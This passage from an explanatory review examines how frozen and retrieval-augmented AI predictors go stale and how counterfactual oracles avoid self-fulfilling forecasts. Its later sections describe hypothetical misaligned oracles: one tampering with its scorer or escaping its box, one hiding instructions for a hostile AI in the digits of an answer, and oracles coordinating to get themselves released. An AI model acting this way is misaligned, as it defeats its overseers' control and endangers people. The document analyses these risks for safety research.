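| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 50% | 50% | 44% | 41% | 43% |

GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by about 4% a year before its training cutoff and 19% a year after it, but its accuracy on true-or-false questions fell more slowly after the cutoff than before. Some of the average decline came from refusals, which Dai and colleagues counted as wrong answers. Mixtral-8x7B, which often refused, averaged only 36% on the true-or-false questions of 2024.

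Claude's accuracy was already falling in 2022 and 2023, well before its cutoff. People keep writing about an event for years, so a dataset contains the least about the months just before it closes. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) describes a similar pattern for medical guidelines, with accuracy declining roughly in a straight line from older to newer ones and no sharp drop at the cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested small models on 18 recurring facts and found that some answers were out of date even by the models' own cutoff. A predictor's knowledge may therefore be older than the date its developers froze the data.

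A model may also remember what happened before its cutoff instead of predicting it. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters by comparing models with different cutoffs on the same forecasting-tournament questions from late 2024. It uses the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 0 for a perfect forecaster and 0.25 for one that always answers 50%. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions from after both cutoffs, the two models were about equally good, with DeepSeek-V3.2 at 0.23 and GPT-5.1 at 0.21.

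The drop at the cutoff therefore overstates how much freezing the training data reduces accuracy, because even a freshly trained predictor has no data about the future. The reduction is the difference in accuracy between a frozen predictor's forecasts and those of a freshly trained one.

There is less evidence on how quickly that difference grows. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that accuracy fell gradually from month to month on questions from May to August 2025. But Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, found no decline when they asked six models about 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. All four Claude models had slightly lower error on questions resolved after June 2025 than on those resolved before 2025.

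This result is weaker than it looks. Two older Qwen models, whose training data ended before either set of questions, also did better on the later set, so the later questions were probably easier. Three of the four Claude models also had training data that ran past the start of the later set. None of the four had much forecasting skill to lose, since their Brier scores on the later questions were only 0.024 to 0.033 better than the score from giving every question the same average probability.

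### Some subjects age faster than others

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) at Apple and the University of Washington compared older and newer models. They divided web pages from May 2013 to July 2024 into 114 monthly batches and trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on the batches in order. They saved a copy of each model after each batch and tested the copies on text from different dates. They measured *perplexity*, which is higher when a model gives the actual text a lower probability.

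The table shows how much higher the copies' perplexity was than that of a model trained on all the months together. The percentages are converted from logarithmic figures for the simplest training method.

| Test text | Text about as new as the training data | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation for PyTorch, a programming library from 2016 | 0% | 19% |
| Programming answers on Stack Overflow | 5% | 15% |
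| News | 0% | 10% |
| Changed facts on Wikipedia | 3% | 7% |
| Documentation for NumPy, an older library | 7% | 7% |
| Mathematics answers | 3% | 1% |

An old copy was at a large disadvantage on PyTorch but had almost none on mathematics. These figures average over gaps of a month and gaps of many years, so they don't give a rate of decline. Perplexity also rises when wording or formatting changes, even if the facts stay the same.

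*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on historical Polish language models, cites earlier findings that making models larger does not by itself prevent this kind of decline, and that further training on newer text repairs only part of it.

Refreshing a model can take fairly little computing power. In the Apple experiments, models updated monthly on a mix of old and new pages nearly matched models retrained from scratch every two years, and used 2.6 times less computing power. But each refresh can bring in records that the previous predictor's answers influenced, so a developer who refreshes frequently loses some of the separation that freezing provides.

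### Models that stop at a chosen date

Some researchers train models only on text from before a chosen date and can then compare the models' predictions with what happened afterwards. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, call the accuracy of such models a "conservative lower bound" on how well events can be forecast, because the answers can't have been in the training text.

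One of the largest is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, they gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured how improbable each one was to the model. Events after 1930 were less probable than earlier ones. The difference was largest for the 1950s and 1960s and then levelled off.

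According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's answers describe a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels. These answers extend the conditions of 1930 into the future.

The model could make some inferences about things that did not exist in 1930. Levine and colleagues showed it a few Python programs and a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places. The model correctly wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. All its correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. So a frozen model can pick up a new rule from its prompt, but in these tests it did not go far beyond the examples it was given.

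A frozen model may also fail to detect that something is new. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters each, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. When asked about Claude Code, a programming tool from February 2025, the 2024 model made up an answer. A predictor that matched the Bayesian posterior should give an uncertain answer here, but it is not yet known whether LawZero's training can achieve this.

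Apparent foresight in these models can come from leaks in the training data. The 13-billion-parameter model talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany because some later text got through the date filter. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, that produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". Developers of historical models have to reconstruct an old dataset from archives that people scanned, edited and labelled much later. A developer who freezes a dataset today does not have this problem, because next year's documents do not exist yet.

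### Supplying recent documents with each question

The main way to keep a frozen model current is *retrieval*. Software searches recent documents and adds the relevant ones to the model's input without changing the weights.

Supplying documents works best when the model lacks only a fact and a reliable document contains it. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested two models on 115 questions about laws that had changed after the models' training cutoffs. Without documents, they scored between 0.08 and 0.21 out of 1 for legal reasoning and for applying the right version of the law. With passages from a curated collection of laws, scores on all measures were between 0.78 and 0.88. Open web search was less reliable, with scores from 0.25 to 0.67.

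Retrieval usually helps less in forecasting, because no document contains the outcome yet. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen et al., 2026) tested nine models on 216 Polymarket questions, with and without an archive of Reddit posts. The software hid every post written after the forecast date, which was the day before each market closed. Retrieval reduced the error of eight of the nine models, with the largest improvement for Qwen3-32B, whose Brier score fell from 0.234 to 0.179. These figures probably overstate the benefit of retrieval, because Ye and colleagues chose questions for which the archive contained strong evidence.

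Other estimates of the benefit of retrieval vary widely. A Substack article, accelxr's *Automated Oracle*, reports that removing retrieval from one forecasting system raised its Brier score by only 0.020, while turning on search in another, AIA Forecaster, cut the score by a factor of 3.6. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports that the second system, which combines news search with several rounds of checking and statistical correction, matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on a standard benchmark. Frozen weights therefore don't rule out excellent forecasts, at least while the underlying model is fairly recent.

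Documents can also make forecasts worse. In *TimeSeek*, Shastri, Mostafa and Lee tested ten models at five stages in the life of 150 prediction markets. Web search improved every model's forecasts on average but worsened them in 12% of the combinations of model and stage. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that news improved some forecasts about finance and sport but worsened others about entertainment and technology. In the Reddit experiments, retrieval made forecasts worse when the archive contained only speculation.

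In Daily Oracle, models' accuracy declined over the years even when they were given relevant documents. Dai and colleagues supplied five relevant articles with each question, and more recent articles generally improved accuracy but did not stop the decline. When they instead supplied the article each question was based on, so that the model only had to read the answer, accuracy rose to around 90%, but most models still did worse on later articles.

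Missing facts can't explain that last decline, because the answer was in the input. Dai and colleagues attribute it to outdated internal representations, meaning that the models had learned how people, institutions and words were related at an earlier time. This is the most direct evidence that freezing training data does more harm than leaving out new facts. The evidence comes from models released in 2023 and 2024, and stronger models may handle unfamiliar text better.

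### How earlier answers return in the documents

With retrieval, the outcomes of deployed answers stay out of training but can appear in later questions. The rule that keeps deployed answers from influencing *D*ₙ does not cover the context *x*, which may include a news story about the effects of last year's forecast.

In this example, a frozen predictor forecasts profits for the company that would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast. It always expects next year's profit to equal the latest one it can find. The company's circumstances stay the same, so each year's profit is still 4.2 plus 0.6 times the forecast.

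| Year | Latest profit in the documents | Published forecast | Resulting profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 8.88 |
| 3 | 8.88 | 8.88 | 9.53 |
| 4 | 9.53 | 9.53 | 9.92 |

The forecasts approach 10.5, the self-consistent prediction. Repeated retraining on the latest profit would produce the same sequence, but here the weights never change. Each answer affects the next only through the documents.

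A more capable predictor could learn more from the same documents. Two years of forecasts and profits are enough to work out the rule 4.2 + 0.6*o*, which describes how readers react. Retrieval can therefore supply knowledge that steering would require, even if the frozen dataset contained nothing about those reactions.

Retrieval does not by itself create an incentive to steer outcomes, because outcomes still don't change the predictor's weights or help developers choose between predictors. But it again allows one answer to affect another, so a series of answers can drift a long way even if each is an honest response to the documents supplied with it.

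Bengio and colleagues limit this route by requiring the predictor to be *stateless*. Its answer may depend only on the current question and context, and it can't store anything between questions. It therefore can't keep private notes on a plan or a record of which users believed its answers.

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that keep notes, giving them daily news from January to March 2026, after the models' training cutoffs. Forecasts improved as news arrived, although the best agent, which used GPT-5.5, reached only 25% accuracy on 330 open-ended questions. Some agents began to treat explanations and lessons from their own earlier notes as established facts, which led to overconfident mistakes. The simulation replayed news that journalists had already written, so the forecasts could not change events and these mistakes came from the notes alone.

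Statelessness would stop the predictor from keeping such notes itself, but the surrounding software could still save old answers and supply them later. Answers would also remain in any newspapers or websites that had published them. If journalists report that the predictor predicts a bank run, a later search may return their articles, which would look like evidence of one.

Developers could reduce this risk by labelling retrieved documents the way they label training records. An article quoting the predictor would then count only as a report of the prediction. Developers could also leave such articles out of the search results. Neither measure would remove the profit of 7.8, which the company really earned.

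### How quickly different questions go stale

How much a frozen predictor loses depends heavily on the question. The studies use different measures, so the timescales below are rough judgements.

| Subject | What changes | When a frozen predictor goes stale | What recent documents can restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established physics and mathematics | New discoveries, but not the underlying laws | Over decades | New results, if the predictor can follow them |
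| Medicine | Treatments and guidelines | Over years | The current guideline |
| Law | Statutes and rulings | On the day a change takes effect | Most of the loss, if the collection is reliable |
| Software | Commands and features | With each major release | Current documentation |
| Politics and news | People in office, alliances and conflicts | Over weeks or months | Recent facts, but not always their significance |
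| Markets | Prices and traders' expectations | Within minutes or days | Often little that traders don't already know |

Within a subject, only some answers change over time. The way a drug binds to a protein does not depend on the year, but the number of patients who will receive it next year depends on prices, regulations and competing drugs.

Markets are difficult even for models with web access. Shastri and colleagues found that some models beat market prices soon after a market opened, when little information was available. On the day before closing, every model did far worse than the market, which by then reflected much more information. Traders may also react to the predictor itself. If enough of them follow its forecasts, prices will no longer respond to news as they did in the frozen training data, which will then be out of date.

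## Scoring only the answers that nobody read

A counterfactual oracle can keep learning after deployment. Whenever the software hides an answer, developers can train the oracle on the outcome, which happened without anyone reading that answer. The oracle can therefore learn from this year's company profits, which are missing from a predictor's frozen training data.

### One question, step by step

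Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the procedure for a deliberately pessimistic case. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and maximizes its reward, and that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, after which it could obtain the highest possible reward.

Take the company that would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast, and suppose the software hides 5% of answers.

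1. A user asks what the company will earn this year.
2. The oracle produces a number, *o*, and the software stores it out of sight.
3. The software makes a random draw, with a 5% chance of an unread episode.
4. In the other 95% of cases, the software gives a reward of zero and shuts the oracle down. Only then does the user see *o*.
5. In an unread episode, nobody ever sees *o*. The software waits for the year to end, looks up the profit in a source chosen beforehand, and rewards the oracle according to its accuracy.

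Under these rules, the oracle can't raise its score by persuading a reader to release it. In step 4 it receives a zero before anyone reads the answer, and in step 5 nobody reads the answer.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) analyses the design with graphs in which arrows show what affects what. In "read mode", the answer can affect the world, but the reward is always zero. The reward depends on the world only in "reward mode", when the answer can't affect the world. The oracle therefore never has both the incentive and the ability to influence the outcome.

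The procedure works only for questions that the software can score without human help. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work and the software hides the answer, someone still has to give the treatment to produce a result to score. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the quality of the answers people read is limited by how well the unread ones are scored.

### Why the best answer is the unread expectation

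Write *E* for the unread episode and *F* for the profit. The reward, *I*_E × *S*(*F*, *o*), is the score in that episode and zero otherwise, so its expected value is

P(*E*) × E[*S*(*F*, *o*) | *E*, *o*] + (1 − P(*E*)) × 0

The answer doesn't affect the draw, so P(*E*) is a constant. Nobody reads *o* in an unread episode, so *o* doesn't affect the profit there either, which means that E[*F* | *E*, *o*] = E[*F* | *E*]. What remains is an ordinary forecasting problem. The proper scoring rule gives the highest expected reward when

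*o* = E[*F* | *E*]

which is the profit to expect if nobody reads the answer.

With squared error, answering 6 earns an expected reward of 0 and answering 10.5 earns −0.05 × 4.5², or about −1.01. If the software scored published answers instead, the ranking would reverse, with 10.5 earning 0 and 6 earning −1.8², or −3.24.

Armstrong and O'Rourke prove the result for a whole family of scoring rules. Each rule starts from a smooth curve *g* that bends upward everywhere:

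*S*_g(*F*, *o*) = *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*) × *g*′(*o*)

The right-hand side is the height, at *F*, of the straight line that touches the curve at *o*. Averaging over *F* gives the height of that line at E[*F*]. A curve that bends upward lies above its tangent lines except where they touch it, so the oracle gets the highest expected score, *g*(E[*F*]), by answering *o* = E[*F*].

This last fact allows other kinds of question. A user can ask which outcome is most likely and how likely it is. The oracle names an outcome and a probability, and the software scores the probability against 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't. With *g*(*o*) = *o*², the best expected scores for naming outcomes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, so the oracle gets the highest expected score by naming the most likely one. The software can also hide the answers to many questions together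 and add up their scores.

The random draw also needs protection. Squared-error scores are never above zero, and a read episode always scores zero, so a read episode scores at least as high as an unread one. An oracle that could influence the draw would score highest by making sure people read every answer.

### Why the oracle must not know which answers people will read

If an oracle could tell in advance that people would read a particular answer, it would get no reward for making that answer accurate. It could answer accurately in the 5% of cases where nobody reads the answer and say anything in the rest, and training would never correct it.

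Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, explains the remedy in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, which applies the same idea to human evaluation of AI systems. The evaluator decides which cases to use for training only after the system has acted. If the system can't predict that choice, it can't tell the training cases from those in which people rely on it, so good behaviour in training has to carry over to use. By contrast, if the software hid answers only at weekends, a system could learn to behave differently on weekdays. Christiano doubts that researchers will ever need a cryptographically secure random number generator for this, but he finds it reassuring that an almost perfectly robust method exists for extreme cases.

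The guarantee is statistical. If the software hides 5% of answers, people will read an average of 19 harmful answers of a given kind for every one the software scores.

### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the method on their 26 invented companies, whose profits without a forecast ranged from 0 to 25. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. It received a list of 26 numbers, with a 1 for the company being forecast and a 0 for every other, and produced a profit forecast. It learned only from episodes in which nobody read its forecast.

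As training went on, the squared error fell to zero in unread episodes but stayed above zero in read ones. Under the rule for how investors react, publishing a forecast of *P* that would be correct if unread produces a profit of 1.3*P*, so the forecast is too low by 0.3*P*. The error is 1.8 for the company that would earn 6 and 7.5 for the one that would earn 25. If users asked about every company equally often, a perfectly trained oracle would have an average squared error of 19.1 on the answers they read.

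The experiment confirms that this training leads to the unread profit. It is only weak evidence about manipulation, because the network had no information about readers and none of its possible answers could have released it.

### A version for plain sequence predictors

The reward formula seems to require an agent that pursues rewards. Christiano asked whether a system that simply predicts the next item in a sequence would work instead, and Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, answered that it would.

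Write *h* for the history of past observations and predictions, *p* for the new prediction and *x* for the next observation. When the software erases a prediction, it adds a marker, *e*, to the history. The system always has to give the best prediction of *x* on the assumption that *e* comes next, including when people will in fact read the prediction. If no information leaks out, then for any two predictions *p* and *p*′

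P(*x* | *h*, *e*, *p*) = P(*x* | *h*, *e*, *p*′)

Armstrong finds such a prediction easier to interpret than a self-consistent one because it describes what would have happened if nobody had seen it. A self-consistent prediction depends on its own effects, so people who don't understand those effects well can't tell in advance what it will be.

Developers can also use the marker to estimate how much influence a forecast could have, by asking for one prediction with *e* and another without it. For the company, the predictions are 6 and 10.5, a difference of 4.5.

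Causal diagrams express the same idea with the actual world and a copy of it. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), people read the answer in the actual world but not in the copy, and the reward depends only on the copy. No arrow leads from the actual world to the reward, so the system has no incentive to give self-fulfilling answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) goes further by letting users see every answer. The system chooses each answer using a model of a world in which nobody reads it, so the answer's accuracy depends on how well the model represents that world.

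### The scheme as ordinary machine learning

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) restates the design in machine-learning terms. The learning is *supervised* because a program compares each answer with a correct one, or label, that the oracle had no part in producing. It is *online* because training never stops. An unread episode is a question that the random draw has selected for training.

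On this view, the zero reward means the program skips the update when people read the answer. Skipping is safer than treating the zero as feedback, because some reinforcement learning methods compare each reward with the average. They would count a zero as an unusually good result and reinforce whatever the oracle had just said.

Dai thinks several dangers remain. Continued training lets an oracle adjust to a changing world, but it may perform badly while it adjusts. An oracle that can't predict human behaviour exactly may approximate it with something that resembles a person but has other values. Training may also produce a network that pursues an objective its developers didn't intend.

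### Tampering with the scorer

Dai at first argued that the oracle couldn't cheat if only a secure program received its answer and that program just measured the distance between two numbers. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the scorer is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle, so a capable enough system might interfere with it. He argued that relying on a scorer that is hard to hack has the same weakness as relying on a sealed box, because developers would still be running a system that looks for ways to hurt them.

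Dai suggested keeping the answer in a memory buffer with minimal processing. Christiano replied that gradient descent doesn't train a network to hack its scorer. A network that did so would have acquired that aim some other way and could equally well interfere with any other part of training.

This exchange changed Dai's mind. Training might produce a network that searches for answers that serve some objective. One such network might try to make its answer match the profit, while another might try to make the scorer report a match. The two behave identically as long as neither can tamper, so developers can't distinguish them by their scores. Even the network that aims for a real match could get one by changing the profit, if it escaped its box. Dai concluded that developers need a system that acts as though it has no influence on the correct answer even when it does. He called this a rather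 unnatural kind of agent, which training might not produce.

The commenters also discussed whether an oracle might sacrifice accuracy in one episode to do better in later ones. One commenter, Ofer, described an algorithm that replaces all of a network's parameters with random ones whenever the network fails an episode. After a long enough run, any network that remained would probably be one whose behaviour also leads to success in future episodes. Ofer later agreed that the argument does not apply to gradient descent, which would change any parameters that made the current answer worse, but he still thought it might apply to evolutionary algorithms. The toy experiment by Krueger and colleagues supports him, since copying the winners among competing learners often produced learners that sacrificed current performance to do better later.

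Evan Hubinger, the lead author of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, thought that ordinary training might also produce such a system, if networks that optimize for the long run are simpler or easier to find. Dai answered that gradient descent should gradually reduce any optimization for later episodes, because it reduces accuracy in the current one. Hubinger was not convinced, because the boundary between episodes is artificial and a system whose answers affect later episodes might naturally keep planning past it. Christiano noted that most common algorithms converge, at least roughly, on good performance within each episode. This is a strong reason to expect short-sighted behaviour on the training questions, but it doesn't show how a network will behave in situations it wasn't trained on.

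### Two oracles and one company

Even a perfectly honest counterfactual oracle can have the wrong target if people get a forecast from another source. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid users to ask another oracle the same question after an episode in which nobody read the answer.

If the software hides oracle A's answer but investors read oracle B's, the profit used to score A is affected by B's forecast. A's best answer is then E[*F* | *E*_A], the expected profit when its own answer is unread, but the user wanted E[*F* | *E*_A, *E*_B], the expected profit when both answers are unread.

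Suppose A and B are identical, each has its own independent 5% draw, and investors follow whichever answer they see. When A's answer is hidden, B's is also hidden 5% of the time, and the company earns 6. In the other 95% of cases, investors read B's forecast and the company earns 4.2 + 0.6*o*. Because both oracles give the same answer,

*o* = 0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × (4.2 + 0.6*o*) = 4.29 + 0.57*o*

and so *o* = 4.29/0.43, or about 9.98. This is close to the self-consistent forecast of 10.5 and far from 6, even though neither oracle ever learned from an answer that people had read.

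If both oracles start at 6, the average profit in their unread episodes is 7.71. Once they have learned to answer 7.71, the average rises to 8.68, and then to 9.24 and 9.56. Oesterheld and colleagues found the same tendency in repeated retraining, repeated gradient descent, prediction markets and the other procedures they analysed, all of which led to self-consistent predictions or came close.

| Arrangement | Forecast the oracles settle on |
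|---|---|
| One oracle, or two that share a draw | 6.00 |
| Two oracles with independent 50% draws | 7.29 |
| Two oracles with independent 20% draws | 8.77 |
| Two oracles with independent 5% draws | 9.98 |
| Two oracles with independent 1% draws | 10.39 |
| Training on answers that people always read | 10.50 |

The problem gets worse when unread episodes are rarer, because investors are then more likely to see B's answer when A's is hidden. Adding oracles also makes it worse. With three oracles and independent 5% draws, the forecast rises to 10.47.

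A shared draw solves the problem by hiding either both answers or neither. The company then earns 6 in every unread episode, and both oracles learn to answer 6. However, investors have no forecast at all 5% of the time, compared with 0.25% when the draws are independent. Every oracle that investors consult also has to take part, which could require rival companies to coordinate.

In the forum post *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Hudson and Treutlein, who also analysed stop-gradients, imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking its own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores the effects of people reading its own forecast but accounts for the effects of people reading the other's. If one gives a forecast that is not self-consistent, the other will adjust to that forecast's effects, and both can stop adjusting only at self-consistent forecasts.

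The same thing can happen with one oracle. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to want an answer to every question, so they may reword a question whose answer was hidden and ask it again. Answers to related questions can also leak information. For example, the software may hide the oracle's forecast of a carmaker's profit while investors read its forecast for the carmaker's engine supplier.

Old answers can have a similar effect. If investors who see no forecast this year rely on last year's, which the software had a 95% chance of publishing, the equation is the same as for two oracles, and the forecast again settles at 9.98.

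A commenter on *Oracle paper*, the forum post announcing Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, suggested that the oracle should assume people will ignore all its future answers as well as the current one, which would let users repeat their questions. Armstrong replied that this makes every answer depend on an extremely unlikely world. If the software has a 5% chance of hiding each answer, the chance that it hides ten in a row is about one in ten trillion, and by then the user would probably be very frustrated and behaving strangely. He preferred to make unread episodes rarer and forbid repeated questions. That works for one oracle with a disciplined user, but it would make matters worse for two companies whose oracles hide answers independently.

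### When the unread world is unusual

Even one missing answer can change how people behave. If investors expect a forecast every January and one year it doesn't appear, they may delay purchases or suspect bad news. Suppose this lowers the company's profit from 6 to 5. The oracle will learn to answer 5, which is accurate for a year when an expected forecast is missing. But the user may have wanted to know what would happen if nobody had expected a forecast.

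*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) raises a more basic objection. These answers are predictions made on the assumption that nobody will read them, and anyone who reads one knows that assumption is false. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer describes the wrong situation. The paper therefore favors self-consistent predictions and tries to address the problem that there are often several.

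This objection is about how useful the predictions are and doesn't affect the argument about incentives. How much it matters depends on how strongly people react to a prediction. An asteroid's path doesn't depend on who reads the forecast, so the unread answer is still right when people read it. In the company example, the unread answer is off by 1.8 once people read it.

An oracle could instead predict what would happen if it did not exist. But someone who brings an important question to an oracle wants an answer, so without that oracle they might build another. The new oracle would also have to predict a world without itself, and the chain of answers could lead back to a self-consistent prediction. Rubi and Johannes consider a world where no oracle is possible, but it would differ greatly from ours. They note that it might contain useful research on AI safety but not good policies for delaying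 advanced AI. Developers also couldn't train an oracle on that world, because no random draw can produce an episode in which oracles are impossible.

A commenter suggested a world in which oracles exist but, as if by a law of nature, nobody can ever read their predictions. Nobody there would gain anything by building a second oracle, which removes the chain, but developers still have no real episodes to learn from.

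Rubi and Johannes also suggest replacing the oracle, in the imagined world, with a simple one that gives fixed answers. If the simple oracle always forecasts a profit of 6 for the company, the main oracle predicts the result of publishing 6, which is 7.8, and the error for readers falls from 1.8 to 1.08. The main oracle has only one correct answer and doesn't need to search for a self-consistent one. But its answer depends on the simple oracle's forecast, and if that oracle always forecast 0, the main oracle would answer 4.2, which is further from the truth than 6.

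### Messages passed back through chains of oracles

A user can ask an oracle scored this way to predict what they will learn in the future. The user could promise that, if the software hides the answer, they will wait a week and then write down the most useful thing they have learned. The oracle's task is to predict that note. In the 95% of cases where the user does see the answer, it would contain the oracle's best guess at what the note would have said.

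Whoever controls the note in the unread future also controls the answer that people read today. Dai lists a version of this problem among the dangers that remain. If an oracle predicts that a hostile AI system or government will take over its training signal, it may give answers that benefit the new controller.

In a longer version, several oracles pass a harmful message backwards in time. Suppose each oracle predicts two days ahead and a hostile AI system will appear on day 10.

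1. An oracle answers a question on day 9, and the software will score it on day 11. If the answer is unread, the hostile system will control the outcome by then. It can give a perfect score to an oracle whose answer contained instructions for building the system sooner.
2. The oracle therefore includes those instructions, perhaps in the last digits of a number. Most of the time people read the answer, and they may build the system on day 9.
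3. Another oracle answers a question on day 8, and the software will score it on day 10. The system may now exist by then, so this oracle has the same reason to include the instructions.

Repeating the argument moves the system's arrival earlier and earlier.

This works only if people find the instructions, follow them and finish the work within the prediction period. The hostile system also has to spend effort rewarding a message that nobody read in its own world, for the sake of a different course of events in which people did read it. If there is no hostile system in the future where the answer goes unread, nothing starts the chain, unless the oracles can coordinate in some other way.

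Developers could break the chain by choosing a date that no prediction period crosses. They could also pause all oracles for a few days after an unread episode, until its outcome is known. Another option is to score an oracle only when the software has hidden every other answer given during its prediction period. Very short prediction periods would leave less time for anyone to build anything.

Short answers would help too. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can only choose from a list of answers that developers consider safe. A profit rounded to the nearest whole number has little room for hidden instructions. But two oracles that may each send five bits (five yes-or-no choices) can together send any of 1,024 messages, and some of those might be dangerous even if every five-bit message is safe.

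### Coordination without contact

Oracles might also coordinate without exchanging messages. In another comment on *Oracle paper*, a reader considers an answer, K, that would make people more likely to release every later oracle. An oracle that is about to answer K might reason that earlier oracles with similar designs probably did the same. Its choice can't change what they did, but it is evidence about it. In symbols, the problem arises if

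P(an earlier oracle answered K | this one answers K) > P(an earlier oracle answered K)

Answering K raises the oracle's estimate of the chance that an earlier oracle is already free and will release it before the software shuts it down.

If the draws are independent, two oracles could make a kind of trade. Each includes in its answer the design of an AI system that will reward the other. When A's answer is unread, people usually read B's, and the system they build from it gives A a perfect score. Including the design barely lowers an oracle's own expected reward, because the design has an effect only when people read the answer, and the oracle gets zero reward in that case anyway.

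Developers could try to build an oracle that considers only what its answer causes. Such an oracle wouldn't start this trade, because its message can't cause its own reward. But it might still join in. If B has visibly committed to sending the harmful design, and the resulting system will reward A only if A sends it too, then sending the design is A's best response.

One proposed repair has A first work out what the world would be like if A, and every system that reasons as it does, gave a fixed harmless answer. A then chooses the best answer for that world, as if its choice had no further influence. B has no reason to offer a trade, because it can't affect A's assumption. B could still pretend that its harmful answer was unavoidable, and A would have to recognize the trick.

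A shared draw removes the opportunity for the trade, because people never read B's answer when A's is hidden. But A's predictions have to account for the draw being shared. If they allow for other oracles outside the arrangement, the same reasoning can apply again.

All these scenarios assume a system that compares answers by their expected reward and reasons about other systems that do the same. Nobody has shown that training on unread episodes would produce such a system. Ofer raised a related worry that an oracle might try to bring about copies of itself that were certain to score well. Christiano pointed out that training would penalize this behaviour if it appeared in training episodes.

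### Does unread scoring make an oracle indifferent to consequences?

Rubi and Johannes point out that a counterfactual oracle is not necessarily consequence-blind, because it may still take account of its answer's influence. They compare it to a person answering who would win a fight between Harry Potter and Superman. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may choose an answer to impress real friends. Likewise, an oracle could predict what would happen if nobody read its answer, while taking into account that people probably will read it, and could choose the answer's wording or last few digits for their effect.

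They think making an oracle counterfactual improves safety only to the extent that it also makes the oracle consequence-blind. They also think full consequence-blindness is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no way to make training more likely to produce it.

A frozen dataset leaves open whether a predictor that fits the old profit records will publish 6 or 10.5, but training on unread episodes settles this. A predictor that answers 10.5 is off by 4.5 whenever its answer is unread, and training corrects it. Rubi and Johannes therefore note that this method can give a different result from training on historical data.

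The correction works only for influence that reduces accuracy in unread episodes. If two wordings of a forecast are equally accurate, scoring favors neither, and a system could choose one for its effect. The same is true of digits too small to affect the score. Rounding numbers and requiring a fixed format for answers would leave fewer such choices.

An oracle whose goal extends to later episodes could have more room to influence people. Rubi and Johannes describe one that tries to maximize its total accuracy over all the questions it will ever answer. It would do best with a rapid stream of easy questions, and might distort a forecast to get people to ask them. An oracle that tries to minimize its total error would do best if people stopped asking. Either might behave perfectly on training questions that gave it no chance to influence what people asked.

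A commenter found this emphasis odd because oracles seemed obviously short-sighted by default. The reply was that short-sightedness probably is the default, but nothing in this kind of training pushes towards it and no existing test can confirm it. Dai had argued that gradient descent does push towards it. The two views are consistent if Dai's argument applies only when a far-sighted oracle would give worse answers during training.

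Rubi and Johannes also think training may favour an oracle that answers honestly, because it has less to do. It only has to estimate probabilities and report them, while an oracle that maximizes its expected score also has to work out which report would score best. That extra step never improves the score in unread episodes.

They would most like an oracle that doesn't know that it exists or that anyone will read its answers. Such an oracle would be consequence-blind, but unread scoring doesn't produce one. Developers would have to find the oracle's knowledge of itself inside the network and remove it, or keep the relevant facts out of its training data. That could be very difficult, because an oracle might work out its own existence from the mere fact that machines can make predictions.

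## What unread answers cost in labels, delay and withheld help

A counterfactual oracle can keep learning after deployment, but only from hidden answers. If the software hides each answer with probability ε, developers need about *n*/ε questions to collect *n* training labels. Collecting 1,000 labels therefore takes about 20,000 questions if ε is 5%, and about 100,000 if it is 1%. Lowering ε slows the learning, and each label still requires someone to go without an answer.

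Rare events require even more questions. If 2% of borrowers default, 1,000 labels will contain about 20 defaults, though the count could easily be 12 or 28 by chance. Collecting 1,000 defaults would take about 50,000 labels, which means a million questions if 5% of answers are left unread.

### How long a label takes to arrive

The software also has to wait for each outcome. If users ask *q* questions a year, each about an event *h* years ahead, the *n*th label arrives after about

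*h* + *n*/(ε*q*) years

Suppose investors ask for 2,000 one-year profit forecasts every year. If developers leave 5% of the answers unread and train only on those, they get 100 labels a year, and the thousandth arrives after 11 years, including the one-year wait for the last outcome. If they trained on every answer, it would arrive after 18 months.

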